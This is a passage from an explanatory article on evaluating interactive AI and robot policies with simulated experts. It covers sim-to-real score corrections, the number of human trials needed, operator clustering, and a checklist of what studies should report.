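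The simulated tasks also have to come from the same pool as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition, because they had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took most of the additional simulated objects from online libraries. They removed library objects unlike any of the real ones, but the two sets may still have differed in difficulty. If the simulated policy scores five points higher on the extra tasks, an unweighted estimate will be five points too high.

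A correction also applies only to the policy it was measured on. If the simulated expert is too accurate on the cases it receives, a policy that asks it twice as often will have roughly twice the gap between simulated and real performance. Suppose the gap is 10 points for policy A and 20 for policy B, and B leads by 5 points in simulation. Applying A's correction to both would leave B 5 points ahead, when it is actually 5 points behind. A fair comparison requires human trials with each policy.

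Retraining a policy has the same effect as switching to another one. The new version asks for help in different states, and if it trained with the simulated expert, it may have learned to exploit that expert. The developer then needs new human trials, though a few may be enough to show that the gap has not changed much. The developer also can't assume that a correction will hold for a different task. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes a feedback method that all kinds of users found easy in a simple grid world but that was ineffective in a Mario game, even with expert users.

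### How many people are enough?

A developer needs about 350 human trials with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. With the weighted correction and a correlation of 0.6 for both policies, about 230 per policy would be enough. Detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly four times as many trials as detecting a 10-point one, so small studies can confirm only large advantages.

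Fewer real sessions may be enough to find faults. If a policy fails in 20% of real sessions, ten sessions have an 89% chance of including at least one failure. But even after 30 sessions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. A small human study is therefore poorly suited to finding rare failures unless the developer deliberately creates situations that make them likely.

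These numbers are valid only if every trial is independent, which is seldom true with experts because each usually does many tasks. Suppose 10 operators do 10 tasks each, and differences between operators account for a tenth of the variance in the results. The 100 trials then give only as much information as about 100/(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 53 independent ones. Twenty operators doing five tasks each would give as much as about 71. Recruiting more experts is usually better than giving each one more tasks, unless the study is about fatigue or trust, which take time to develop.

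### What a study should report

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues recommend reporting realism, the effects on individual agents and agreement with the reference ranking together, and tying each claim to the evidence for it. For a study with a simulated expert, a useful report would include:

- **The claim.** The authors should say whether they claim that a method can work, that it beats another method, that it will reach a certain score or that it has a certain fault.
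- **How the expert was made.** This means the script, training data or prompt, the exact version of any language model, and what the expert can see that a person could not.
- **The expert's performance.** Readers need its accuracy for each kind of case, especially those in which the policy asks for help, along with its delay, its availability and the cost of a request.
- **The values that change the conclusion.** If one policy beats another only when experts answer within ten seconds, that belongs next to the main result.
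- **The role of each simulated expert.** The authors should list which ones they used for training, selection and the final test, and how many versions of the policy they compared.
- **The human trials.** Important details are the number of experts, the number of tasks for each, how the researchers chose both, and whether the policy changed afterwards.
- **The uncorrected and corrected scores.** With these should come the correlation per task, the weight and the confidence interval, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from people.

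Researchers who run no human trials can still report the first five items, but they should describe the score as a result with that particular simulated expert, not as an estimate of performance with people.
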